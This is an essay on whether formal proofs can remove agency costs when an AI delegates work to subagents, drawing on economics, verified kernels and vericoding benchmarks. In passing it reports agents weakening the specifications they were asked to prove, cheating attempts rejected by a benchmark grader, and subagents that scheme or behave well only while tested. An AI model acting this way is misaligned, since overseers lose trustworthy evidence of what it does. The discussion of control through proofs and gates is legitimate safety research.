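# Can formal verification of delegated code remove agency costs inside a single AI?

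## Delegation, agency costs and what a formal proof establishes

Agency costs are the losses that come from delegating a task to someone whose conduct one cannot fully observe or control. Economists developed the idea to study firms, where shareholders delegate to managers and managers delegate to their staff. In computer science, formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise written requirement in every case that a stated model covers. A large AI system that splits its work among many programs is somewhat like an employer, but it might avoid an employer's losses if it could prove how each program will behave before starting it.

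An AI that runs a factory, for example, might need parts every day from several hundred suppliers and hand the buying to a separate program. The AI sets a budget and a list of needs, and the program collects quotes, negotiates, places orders and reports what it bought. The program makes thousands of choices an hour, and the AI sees almost none of them, because watching each choice would take about as much computation as making it. Some weeks the parts are expensive. The weekly report looks the same whether prices rose, the program stopped at the first quote, or it favours one supplier because of an unintended quirk in its training.

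The principal here is the AI as a whole, or whichever part of it makes the central decisions. The buying program is a subagent, meaning a program, hand-written or learned, that receives a task and chooses actions by itself. Several AIs could together build a merged AI to pursue an agreed combination of their goals. The question matters most in that case, because the writer Wei Dai has argued that such mergers would avoid the coordination costs of human firms. If the merged AI's own parts work against it, those costs remain inside the merged AI.

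One answer is that a proof made when the subagent is built removes agency costs. A more modest proposal is to contain them by requiring a proof of each action before it takes effect. Sceptics hold that agency costs would remain with either kind of proof. Hardly anyone has written on this exact question, so the arguments have to draw on work about firms, markets for AI services and verified operating systems, which doesn't always apply easily to a single AI.

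### What delegation costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard definition of agency costs. It describes an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to decide. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes make decisions the principal would not have wanted. Agency cost is the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (guarantees that it will not do harm, or will pay compensation if it does), and the residual loss, which is the loss from decisions that still diverge from what the principal wants after both sides have done all the monitoring and bonding worth doing.

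Jensen and Meckling count budget limits and operating rules as monitoring, so a spending cap on the buying program counts even if nobody ever looks at an order. They define agency cost as a sum that includes spending on monitoring. A principal that secures perfect obedience through very expensive audits therefore still bears a high agency cost, and the same would be true if it used very expensive proofs.

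Jensen and Meckling's paper is about owners and top managers, but they add in a footnote that agency costs arise at every level of the firm, because managers cannot control their subordinates perfectly or for free, and subordinates can turn some of the firm's resources to their own ends. They thought the lower levels were harder to analyse because the obligations there vary so much and people seldom write them down. An AI may be better placed in this one respect, because it delegates in code, which is about as explicit as an arrangement can get.

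Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, explains why a principal cannot always secure good conduct by writing it into the contract. The outcome depends on both the agent's action and luck, and the principal sees only the outcome. A contract cannot reward or punish an action that the principal cannot observe, so the agent has an opportunity to act against the principal's interest. This problem is called moral hazard. Full observation would remove it, because the principal could then use what Holmstrom calls a forcing contract, which penalises any action other than the agreed one.

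In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort sets the average time that a machine runs before it breaks down, and the owner sees only how long it ran. The repairman dislikes risk, so tying his pay to the running time is costly, and the owner does it sparingly. Under the best available contract, the repairman puts in half the effort the owner would require if effort were visible, and a weighted sum of the two parties' gains falls from 3/4 to 9/16. Holmstrom also proves that any further information about the action, however noisy, can make both sides better off if the contract uses it properly. This is a reason for an AI to keep even patchy logs of what its subagents do.

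### A bonus, worked through

A smaller example separates the pieces. A task succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent works and 0.6 if it shirks. Working costs the agent 1, shirking costs nothing, and the principal sees only success or failure. Suppose the principal pays a bonus b on success and nothing on failure. The agent expects 0.9b − 1 from working and 0.6b from shirking, so it works only if

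0.9b − 1 ≥ 0.6b, which gives b ≥ 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33.

With the smallest bonus that induces effort, the agent's expected pay is 0.9 × 3.33 = 3. Effort costs the agent 1, so it keeps a surplus of 2. The principal pays three times the cost of effort because an agent that shirks still succeeds 60% of the time. Effort adds only 30 percentage points to the chance of success, and the bonus must be large enough for that increase to cover the agent's cost.

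If the principal can verify the effort itself, it pays 1 for proven work and nothing otherwise. The agent has no better option, so its pay falls from 3 to 1 and its surplus disappears.

Verifying effort can create value as well as transfer it from the agent to the principal. If success is worth S to the principal, effort adds 0.3S in expected value. When the principal can verify effort, inducing it costs 1, so it is worthwhile for any S above 3.33. When effort is hidden, inducing it costs 3, so it is worthwhile only if S exceeds 10. If effort is hidden and S is between 3.33 and 10, the principal therefore lets the agent shirk, although both could gain from the work.

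The result assumes that the agent has no money to lose. If the principal could fine it 2 for failure and pay it 1.33 for success, the agent would work for an expected payment of 1, with no surplus and no need for proof. (An agent that dislikes risk, like the repairman, would want extra pay to accept such a gamble.) It is hard to say what a fine would be for a subagent that owns nothing, which is one reason to look at proof instead. Holmstrom wrote about observation, and extending his result to proof is fairly safe, because the argument requires only that the principal know which action the agent takes, however the principal learns it.

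### What changes inside one AI

Because subagents need no wages, the agency costs inside a single AI don't include bonuses, surplus or bargaining over shares. The remaining costs are monitoring, lost performance and refused delegation.

Using the same numbers, suppose a successful purchase is worth 20 to the AI and proper work by the subagent uses computation worth 1. Faithful delegation succeeds 0.9 of the time and yields 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17. A subagent that stops at the first quote succeeds 0.6 of the time and yields 0.6 × 20 = 12. If the AI does the buying itself, it succeeds 0.9 of the time but ties up central capacity worth 5, which leaves 13. An AI that expects shirking will therefore keep the task, since 13 is more than 12, and give up 4 compared with faithful delegation. If an audit costing 3 per purchase reliably secures full work, the yield is 14, so the AI delegates with audits,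 and its agency cost is 3, all of it monitoring. A proof that costs 600 once and covers every later purchase becomes cheaper than the audits after 200 purchases. These figures are invented, but it seems right that auditing costs grow with the number of actions while the cost of a proof about the program does not.

Proposals for today's AI systems already include refusing to delegate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, concludes that an AI should do a task itself if the task is too simple to justify the overhead of negotiating, contracting and verifying. The paper also proposes that an AI delegate only tasks whose results it can check precisely, and keep splitting other tasks until the available methods, such as automated tests or formal proofs, can check each piece. It calls delegation with such checks "trustless". Open-ended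 research is its example of work that still needs either a trusted subagent or resource-intensive oversight.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also adapts the older remedies of monitoring and bonding, which become recorded traces, explanations, constraints and logs of what an agent had permission to do. It agrees with economists that these measures reduce the loss but do not eliminate it.

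Shirking requires a gap between what a subagent pursues and what the principal wants, and training can open one even when nobody pays the subagent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models a commercial version in which an agent secretly chooses which language model to run and how many tokens (the units of text in which such models compute) to use. The client sees only the quality of the answer. The agent receives a fixed share of the value and bears the computing cost, so when its share is low it runs the cheap model or does nothing. The paper's formulas imply that, when only one model is available, the client's best contract gets the agent to use exactly half the tokens that would maximise the joint gain. A single AI has no internal revenue share, but developers often train programs on a score that weighs quality against computing cost, and a subagent trained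 with too much weight on cost would skimp on computing in the same way.

Some experimental evidence suggests that language models respond to such gaps. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, put models into a text game where an agent can either keep a small private reward or give it up to uncover a danger that threatens another agent. Malenfant varied the size of this sacrifice and the agent's share of the team's payoff, and calculated the break-even share, above which helping leaves the agent better off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this threshold almost exactly. It never helped just below the threshold, helped 68.9% of the time at it, and always helped just above it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, although it had worked out the payoffs correctly. Yet in the full game, where Malenfant did not script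 the partner's behaviour, Claude Fable 5 stopped helping at sacrifices well below those GPT-5.6 Sol still made. I find it hard to infer a stable disposition from these results.

Besides hidden action, a principal faces a second problem when it cannot tell which kind of subagent it has. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies both problems to systems in which a supervising model hands subtasks to others. Moral hazard covers what a subagent does unseen after it has the task, and adverse selection covers what it conceals about itself beforehand. The paper also applies these concepts to scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the principal's. A subagent that secretly works against the principal now is a case of moral hazard. One that behaves well until it has won trust and authority, and only then acts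 on its own goals, is a case of adverse selection. In economics, the signing of a contract separates the two problems. Rauba and colleagues suggest deployment to the public as the equivalent, and for a subagent inside one AI the natural choice would be the moment when the AI starts it up and gives it authority.

A subagent can have information that its supervisor lacks even when it isn't concealing anything. Rauba and colleagues give several reasons. The subagent has read material that never entered the supervisor's context window, the text a model can take in at once. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights that nobody can readily interpret. Its explanations may omit much of the reasoning behind a decision, or misdescribe it. The supervisor could in principle read everything, but its own context window is limited, models lose track of details in long texts, and following every step would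 leave little reason to delegate.

They consider the objection that better technology will let AIs observe their subagents completely, and reply that seeing internal states would not reliably reveal intent. This reply is weaker against proof than against observation, because proving something about a program does not require anyone to watch it run or work out what it intends. They propose incentives as the remedy. In their goldmine example, a $100 bonus for a rich find raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. They do not say what would serve as the bonus for a subagent.

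Error produces the same losses even when the agent has no conflicting goal. Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, assumed agents who are honest and dutiful but not fully competent, and found that, with one exception, the predictions of agency theory stayed essentially the same. A buying program that misreads a currency and one that secretly favours a supplier can leave identical accounts. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that the opacity of current AI systems makes it hard to tell incompetence from malice. This is a serious problem for a principal who relies on incentives, because a bonus does not improve a program that already performs as well as it can.

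### What a proof consists of

A formal proof about a subagent involves four things. The first is the program, in the exact form that will run. The second is the specification, which states in a formal language what the program must do or must never do. The third is the environment model, which describes what the proof assumes about everything outside the program, such as how suppliers respond and how the hardware behaves. The fourth is the proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects a proposed proof by fixed logical rules.

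Write P for the program, E for the set of environments that the model allows, and φ for the specification. The guarantee then has this form:

for every environment e in E, and every run r of P in e, r satisfies φ.

Suppose the buying program's specification is that it never spends more than 10,000. The program keeps a running total, which starts at zero, and places an order only if the total plus the quoted price is at most 10,000. The proof is an induction on the number of orders. The total starts within the limit, and if it is within the limit before an order, the check keeps it there afterwards, whatever price the supplier quotes. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of orders, and proving this doesn't require simulating the market or predicting prices.

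One step in that argument is an assumption about the world, that the supplier charges the price it quoted. If the environment model includes this assumption, the proof succeeds, but the guarantee covers only suppliers who behave that way. If the model allows surcharges at settlement, the induction fails at that step and no valid proof exists. Such a failure is often useful because it shows the programmer what has to change. Here, the program could pay through a system that rejects any charge above the quote.

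The specification needs as much care as the model. A program that buys nothing would satisfy a specification that only forbids overspending. To replace the bonus of 3.33, the principal needs a proof of effort, such as a proof that the program obtains five quotes for every order and takes the cheapest one that fits the part. This rules out stopping at the first quote but does not cover how hard the program haggles. Economists call agreements with such gaps incomplete contracts.

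Some methods called verification do not give this kind of guarantee. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, separates verification, which determines whether an agent's plan satisfies a specification, from enforcement, which deals with violations, for instance by blocking an unsafe action as the agent attempts it. Under verification it lists theorem proving and model checking (an automatic search through the states of a formal model), but also the use of one language model to judge another's plan, which may help but does not provide a proof.

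### Proof and testing

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results. If a program fails in one situation out of a million, ten thousand random tests will miss the failure about 99% of the time. A subagent with a hidden goal is even harder to catch, because it can behave well whenever it detects a test. Even a buying program that simply starts diverting orders on a certain date next year will pass every test run this year, unless the tester changes the clock. No one can prove that this program orders correctly, because the proof would have to cover next year's runs as well.

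Good test scores can also depend on a regularity in the test. In another of Malenfant's experiments, an automatic method for improving prompts raised the team success of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, but the model almost stopped checking for hidden dangers. It had learned to rely on the fact that the most attractive option in the game was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this regularity and to zero when he reversed it. A specification that required the check would have exposed the shortcut at once, but the shortcut would have passed verification if the specification covered only team success and the environment model contained the same regularity.

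The best practical evidence that verified code behaves as proved comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). Its developers proved that the code behaves as its specification describes "and nothing more". They report no functional correctness defect in the 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed that proof in 2009, over more than fifteen years of testing and use. In that time they did find defects in unverified configurations of the kernel, and small ones in the unverified code around the proof. They also cite a study of C compilers, the programs that translate C code into machine instructions. The researchers in that study spent about six years of processor time searching for bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. In its verified middle stages, they found none of the wrong translations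 of the kind they had found in every other compiler they tested.

The seL4 developers still run hundreds of tests for every code change. Some cover the unverified parts, and some check whether the specification describes what people wanted, which no proof against that specification can establish. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, because those are much more likely to cause problems. A kernel is also far more orderly than a purchasing agent, so seL4's record shows that formal verification can work but not how far it extends.

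Within its assumptions, though, a proof deals with malice and error in the same way, because it guarantees how the program behaves when run, whatever the intentions behind it. If the buying program can overspend in some environment that the model allows, the claim that it never overspends is false, and a sound checker will reject any purported proof of it. This holds whether the overspending comes from an arithmetic slip, a bad habit picked up in training or a plan to enrich a supplier. The principal therefore does not need to diagnose the cause, which it could not do from the weekly report.

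The principal also does not need to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the checker examines every step. The subagent's builder, or even the subagent itself, can supply it. If we extend Jensen and Meckling's terms to this case, producing the proof is a bonding cost and checking it is a monitoring cost. Checking usually takes little effort, while producing a proof can take a great deal. The residual loss is the harm the subagent can still do while meeting its specification, plus the harm it can do in environments the model does not cover.

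## The case that proof at construction removes the problem

If a principal could prove, before starting a subagent, that the subagent will do its job properly, the principal would never have to watch it afterwards. This idea began with a short message about mergers that Wei Dai sent in July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) starts from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on higher agency costs.

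Dai suggested that AIs would get better terms. Two of them can build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it), then transfer all their information and assets to it. Each original AI has to verify only once, during construction, that the new AI will try to maximise the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what source code an existing AI is running, presumably because an existing AI could show its partner one program and run another, whereas both parties can inspect a program they build together. Dai added that, if this analysis is right, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one.

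If verification is needed only once, its cost can be worth paying when the parties cooperate for long enough. Suppose trading costs two parties 10 a year, while merging would cost human firms 12 a year in extra agency costs, so the firms stay separate. Two AIs that can verify a joint successor for a single payment of 50 should merge if they expect to cooperate for more than five years. Over twenty years, they would pay 50 for verification instead of 200 for trading.

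But the merged AI is larger, and it may delegate more. If it loses 8 a year more to its own subagents than the two AIs lost separately, the twenty-year cost of merging is 50 + 160 = 210, and trading was the better choice. In general, with trading costs t, a one-off verification cost V and extra internal agency costs a, merging is cheaper over n years only if

V + na < nt, which gives a < t − V/n.

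As n grows, V/n shrinks towards zero, and the AIs face the same comparison between a and t that human firms face. Dai's 2008 claim is about the merged AI itself, and Dai does not discuss the programs that AI later delegates to in the message.

Dai returned to the subject in two posts in 2019. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* again describes AIs merging by combining their utility functions. It argues that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so preserving human legal institutions for their sake is probably futile. It adds that if humans can shut down or change an AI and its "successors/subagents", that AI apparently could not merge with one that lacks this feature. The post does not mention subagents elsewhere.

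The other post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, is more relevant to delegation. Coordination costs among humans grow faster than the number of people involved, and Dai thinks this is why companies stop growing at a certain size. Dai argues that if a company's workers were all AIs aligned to the chief executive's intentions, almost all the internal costs caused by differences in values, including principal-agent problems and monitoring, would disappear. The workers could be copies of one AI, and they would not need explicit utility functions. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel likewise expects no principal-agent problem among an AI firm's staff, but he expects a worse one between the firm and its outside shareholders, and he is only 25% confident that the essay is roughly right.

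The 2008 message applies verification during construction only to the merged AI. The post on economies of scale describes subordinates without agency costs, but it assumes that they are aligned and does not explain how the chief executive would know. Combining the two gives the position at issue here, that an AI can verify each subordinate while building it, much as the AI's own makers verified the AI. Dai does not make this claim in any of the three texts.

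### From the merged AI to its subagents

The extension is easiest if the merged AI delegates only to exact copies of itself. A proof about a program holds for every copy of that program, as long as the copy works in conditions the environment model covers. But copies of a large AI are expensive. In the earlier purchasing example, an AI that delegated only to copies would get 13 from each purchase instead of 17.

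An AI will therefore want smaller, specialised programs, and each kind needs its own specification and proof. Verifying a merger takes one specification, built from utility functions the merging AIs already have. To delegate, the merged AI has to turn the combined function into statements about quotes, parts and delivery dates, and do something similar for every other kind of task, for as long as it keeps delegating.

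In its strongest form, the position rests on six premises.

1. For every task worth delegating, the principal can write a specification that leaves out nothing it cares about, so that any program meeting it does the job as the principal would want.
2. For every such specification, the principal can obtain a program that meets it and a proof that it does.
3. If the program needs learned components, the proof covers them, or ordinary code can replace them without much loss.
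4. The environment model includes every situation the subagent will meet, and the trusted computing base (the hardware and software that must work correctly for a proof to mean anything in practice) does work correctly.
5. The program that runs is the program in the proof, and it stays the same for as long as it runs, or changes only in ways the proof allows.
6. Writing the specification, finding the proof and checking it cost less than the agency costs they save.

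If all six premises hold, the principal has no reason to monitor its subagents, because it already knows that they will do what it wants. Residual loss is negligible, and the only remaining agency cost is the one in premise 6, which is incurred once. A weaker version of the argument restricts the premises to some class of tasks and concludes that agency costs disappear for those tasks.

### Proofs from an untrusted prover

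The fullest argument for relying on proof comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who proposed in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that humans run powerful AIs only if the AIs provably meet human requirements. Extending this proposal to an AI and its subagents makes the case more favourable, since an AI is less likely than a human to be outwitted by the programs it builds.

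Tegmark and Omohundro start from the claim that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Finding a proof is a search through strings of symbols, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If each step offers two choices, a proof of 40 steps has about a trillion candidates, but checking one candidate means going through only its 40 steps. They point to Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, which has a checker of only 300 lines of Python that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

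In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, AI may write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Such code comes with a proof that it behaves as required, and the recipient checks the proof before running the code.

They also expected search to become much easier for AI, because a good prover splits a theorem into smaller claims. Splitting the 40-step proof into two 20-step proofs reduces the candidates from a trillion to about two million. This reduction depends on knowing which intermediate claim to aim for, and finding that claim is often the hard part.

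Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that proof is the only safe basis for control. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof from that theory. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a capable adversary may find it. This is a good reason to be wary of an unproved subagent that might be hostile. But the principal may still be unable to get the proof it wants, because a proof can exist and be too long to find.

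Their proposal leaves two of the premises to other work. They want humans, with AI's help, to keep control of specifications, so they do not claim that proof establishes premise 1. For premise 3, they expect neural networks to discover useful methods and AI tools to translate these into ordinary code that is easier to verify. They call this expectation controversial.

### The price of a proof

In 2023 premise 6 looked weak. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves cited the verified kernel seL4 as a "gargantuan effort". *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and its main correctness proofs have about 165,000 lines, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. Libraries and supporting material bring the total to about 200,000 lines. The developers' 2009 paper reported that the proof took about 20 person-years.

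Changes also took a lot of work. When the team added a way for programs to reply to callers, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. Repeating this work would be a bigger problem for an AI than the initial verification, because a buying program needs new instructions whenever the factory changes its products. The paper also cites evidence that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement proved, so a specification ten times longer would need about a hundred times as much proof.

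By 2025 language models could help write proofs, but they didn't always save time. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the verification company Galois describes using Anthropic's coding agent to formalise an old research paper in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks. The agent could do many complex steps alone, but the engineer thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand, mostly because of rare conceptual mistakes that took a long time to undo.

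Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (September 2025) measured this ability more systematically in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. In vericoding, a model is given a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The researchers collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested nine models, in most cases with five attempts per task. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave many proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires the model to write out more of them.

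The percentages cover 6,861 of the tasks, because the team removed faulty ones and separately scored a large Lean collection with weak specifications. They count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model in Lean, OpenAI's GPT-5, solved 18%. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, so even the Dafny result was far from showing that models could write a verified purchasing agent.

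Eight months later, Yao (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean specifications for an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. The nine earlier models had together solved about 31% of these. With the original set-up and no reasoning before it answered, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than GPT-5 had. Yao then let it reason, keep its failed attempts in view and search Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty. The ten-call run cost about 15 cents per specification at list prices, assuming ideal reuse of earlier text, and the fifty-call run used about twice as many tokens.

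The hardest group was 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of them after twenty calls and 42 after thirty. A principal that stopped after twenty calls would have concluded that most of these proofs were out of reach. Failing to find a proof within a fixed number of calls is therefore weak evidence that a subagent is faulty, or even that the proof is difficult.

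### A gap between tests and proofs

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a 2026 paper by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, seems to contradict Yao. They had models write Lean programs, tested the programs, and then asked each model to prove its programs correct, with up to fifty attempts. One of their benchmarks was Verina, a set of 189 small programming tasks that the other two studies also used, so the results are easy to compare.

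| Study | Models and set-up | Verina tasks solved with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Nine models combined, five attempts each | 25.4% |
| Amrollahi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, up to fifty proof attempts | 15.3% |
| Amrollahi and colleagues | GPT-5.1, up to fifty proof attempts | 18.5% |
| Yao | GPT-5.4 without reasoning, five attempts | 21.7% |
| Yao | GPT-5.4 with reasoning and library search, ten calls | 60.3% |
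| Yao | The same, fifty calls | 96.3% |

The number of attempts cannot explain the difference, since both studies allowed about fifty. Amrollahi and colleagues used older models, kept the default settings and limited each response to 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for a long proof. Their models got error messages from Lean but, as far as the paper describes, no library search. They also had to prove whatever program they had already written, while Yao's models could rewrite the program to make the proof easier. No one has tested these differences one at a time. But GPT-5.4 rose from 21.7% to 96.3% when Yao changed the set-up, which suggests that the low figures come more from how people used the models than from limits on what the models could prove.

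With Claude Opus 4.6, 60% of the Verina programs passed every test but ended with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of these programs are probably correct, but a principal without evidence of that has to go on monitoring. On a second benchmark, VeriBench, each model proved only one of the 153 programs correct. Yao did not try VeriBench, so it is unclear whether a better set-up would close the gap there.

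### Whole systems in late 2026

Small functions are a poor stand-in for a subagent with many interacting parts. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. In the main test, agents had 90 minutes per project to write both the code and the proofs. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects.

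Ye and colleagues count only complete projects as successes, because most of a project's specifications can be proved while the one that matters is not. The failures clustered, typically because a group of unproved specifications depended on a few general facts about the whole system that the agent never found. Of the specifications that the best configuration left unfinished, the grader rejected 14% as attempts to cheat. More time might have helped somewhat, but this configuration reached 25 of its 27 successes in the first half of the session.

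With much more time and human guidance, agents have verified an operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Anthropic's coding agent to verify xv6, a 6,657-line kernel that MIT uses for teaching and that was not designed for verification. The work took 102 days, including building the necessary theory from scratch. Even if both researchers worked every day, that is less than 0.6 person-years, compared with about 20 for seL4.

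The two kernels are not equivalent. The xv6 proof extends to the compiled machine code and a detailed model of the processor, and covers several cores running at once, but it does not yet show that one program cannot leak data to another. The development has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel. That is more than ten times seL4's ratio, yet it took far less human labour, so proof length is clearly no longer a good measure of the work involved. When the researchers changed the kernel's source code, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. Building and checking everything takes 81 minutes on a machine with 24 processor cores, which is fast for a kernel but too slow for a subagent that has to start within seconds.

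Other projects report similar savings. The developers of F*, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, describe in *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* how agents wrote a verified memory manager for the language OCaml and a verified version of TLS 1.3, a protocol that secures internet connections. Each has more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that agents wrote and verified, estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. *SpecAgent* (2026) automates much of the verification of C programs, including writing the annotations that the proof tool needs, for about 62 cents and 28 minutes per program. The paper compares this with five months of manual work on one real program, though that program was probably much harder than the paper's test cases.

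Premise 6 is therefore much stronger than it was in 2023. Premise 2 is stronger too, at least for ordinary software with a clear specification.

The xv6 project also involved delegation, with two researchers as principals and many AI agents doing the work. The researchers sent 6,058 prompts, and the agents ran for a combined 2,153 hours. The researchers did not need to read the proofs, because a proof checker checked them. As Tegmark and Omohundro would predict, an agent could not get a false proof accepted.

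The trouble came from the statements being proved. Early in the project, agents would sometimes change a specification to make its proof easier, or weaken a definition until it guaranteed nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich dealt with this by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files, so that agents knew which files to leave alone. Near the end they discovered that their theorem about recovery from crashes guaranteed nothing about files saved before a crash, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. The checker did not flag the problem because the theorem was true.

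### Cheaper proofs and the agency costs that remain

In the earlier example, an audit cost 3 per purchase and a proof cost 600, so the proof broke even after 200 purchases. Suppose that 100 of the 600 was for writing and reviewing the specification and 500 was for finding the proof. If the cost of finding proofs falls by a factor of thirty, the total falls to about 117, and the proof breaks even after 39 purchases. Many short-lived subagents then become worth verifying, and an AI can delegate work that it would otherwise have kept. But even if finding proofs became free, the principal would need 34 purchases to recover the cost of the specification.

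*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), whose author used AI agents to design a verified chip in weeks, draws much the same distinction: generative AI has reduced the work of producing proofs but not, by itself, the work of trusting them. For xv6, the statement of the main theorem depends on more than 4,600 lines of definitions, not counting the processor model and libraries. Someone has to check that these definitions match what the researchers meant. AI can help with that review, but then the principal needs a reason to trust the reviewer, and a proof checker cannot provide one. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, this review is monitoring and therefore still an agency cost.

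Making proofs easier to produce also does not directly reduce the residual loss. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes two defects that proof did not catch: an encoder for quantum-resistant cryptography that was correct for only one choice of parameters, and a mix-up in how a program derived its keys. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding results, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language. A subagent verified against such a specification could have a valid proof and still fail its principal.

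The xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything. The researchers ran the system to check that it does. This gap is small for a kernel, since anyone can see whether it works, but for a buying program it is the original problem of shirking. To rule this out, a principal must also prove that the subagent eventually acts, and acts well enough.

Requiring proof can itself create a loss. In five of the runs that Ye and colleagues examined, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. They proved all 250 specifications this way, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code, but the new programs were less efficient, which none of the specifications ruled out. An AI that accepts only proved subagents gives their builders a reason to make the same trade. Unless it also specifies efficiency,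 it will end up with slower programs.

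## The case for proving each action instead of the whole subagent

An AI could also leave its subagents unproved and require a proof for each action they take. A subagent could then be a neural network that nobody understands, and its builder would not have to slow it down to make it provable. The subagent could affect the outside world only by sending requests to a gate, which would carry out an action only if the request included a proof that the action satisfies the agreed constraints. This limits the harm a bad subagent can do, but it does not ensure that the subagent does its task well.

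### Who writes the proof and who checks it

Operating systems posed a similar problem in the 1990s. A program that needs only some of the packets arriving from a network runs faster if it can install its own filter inside the kernel, but faulty or malicious code there can damage the whole machine. Necula and Lee proposed proof-carrying code, on which Tegmark and Omohundro build, to address this problem in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). Necula developed the theory further in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

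The recipient of the code first publishes a safety policy. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, a kernel keeps a table with a tag and a data word for each user. A user's code may read that user's entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The producer writes the code and a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient uses the code and the policy to work out which statement needs a proof, and a small checker tests whether the supplied proof establishes it. If it does, the recipient can run the code any number of times without further checks.

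The recipient does not need to trust the producer, because the producer cannot get unsafe code accepted by proving an easier statement. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. In a later textbook chapter with the same title, Necula adds that the recipient must confirm that the proof uses only the permitted rules and matches the actual code.

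Checking a packet filter took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in the interpreted language that many systems used to keep filters safe. The main practical difficulty was finding the proofs. Necula and Lee used tools that found them automatically for these filters, but did not think full automation was possible in general. They noted that a producer could make a proof easier by adding run-time checks, which would slow the code somewhat.

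Requiring a proof of every action is a much stricter form of run-time checking. Necula's code producer proves the whole program once, which is feasible for a short filter but would be far harder for a large neural network. If a gate checks each action instead, nobody has to prove anything about the network.

### How Proof-Carrying Contracts work

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, designed such a gate for AI agents. It is meant for a person who delegates to an assistant that might make mistakes, or a client who hires another company's agent and cannot inspect it. The agent runs in a sandbox and reaches the outside world only through a program called the Airlock. The agent reasons and calls tools as usual, but each call must carry a proof, which the agent can write itself or get from a separate prover.

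A formal contract in this system includes a state s, which records whatever matters to the agreement, such as the money committed, the hotels booked and the time. It also includes a constraint C, which each state either satisfies or breaks. The agent sees only part of the state, written View(s), which might leave out the contents of a passport.

A tool T is an operation such as booking a hotel. Its transition model, D_T, specifies which states s′ may occur while the tool runs with input i from a starting state s. These include states partway through the operation and states resulting from changes other people make while it runs. The model may include states that never occur, but it must not omit any that can.

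A call is admissible in state s, written A_T(i, s), if both of these conditions hold:

- at least one state s′ satisfies D_T(i, s, s′);
- every state s′ that satisfies D_T(i, s, s′) also satisfies C.

If the agent's view is v, it has to prove the following statement, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the obligation:

for every active state s, if View(s) = v and s satisfies C, then A_T(i, s).

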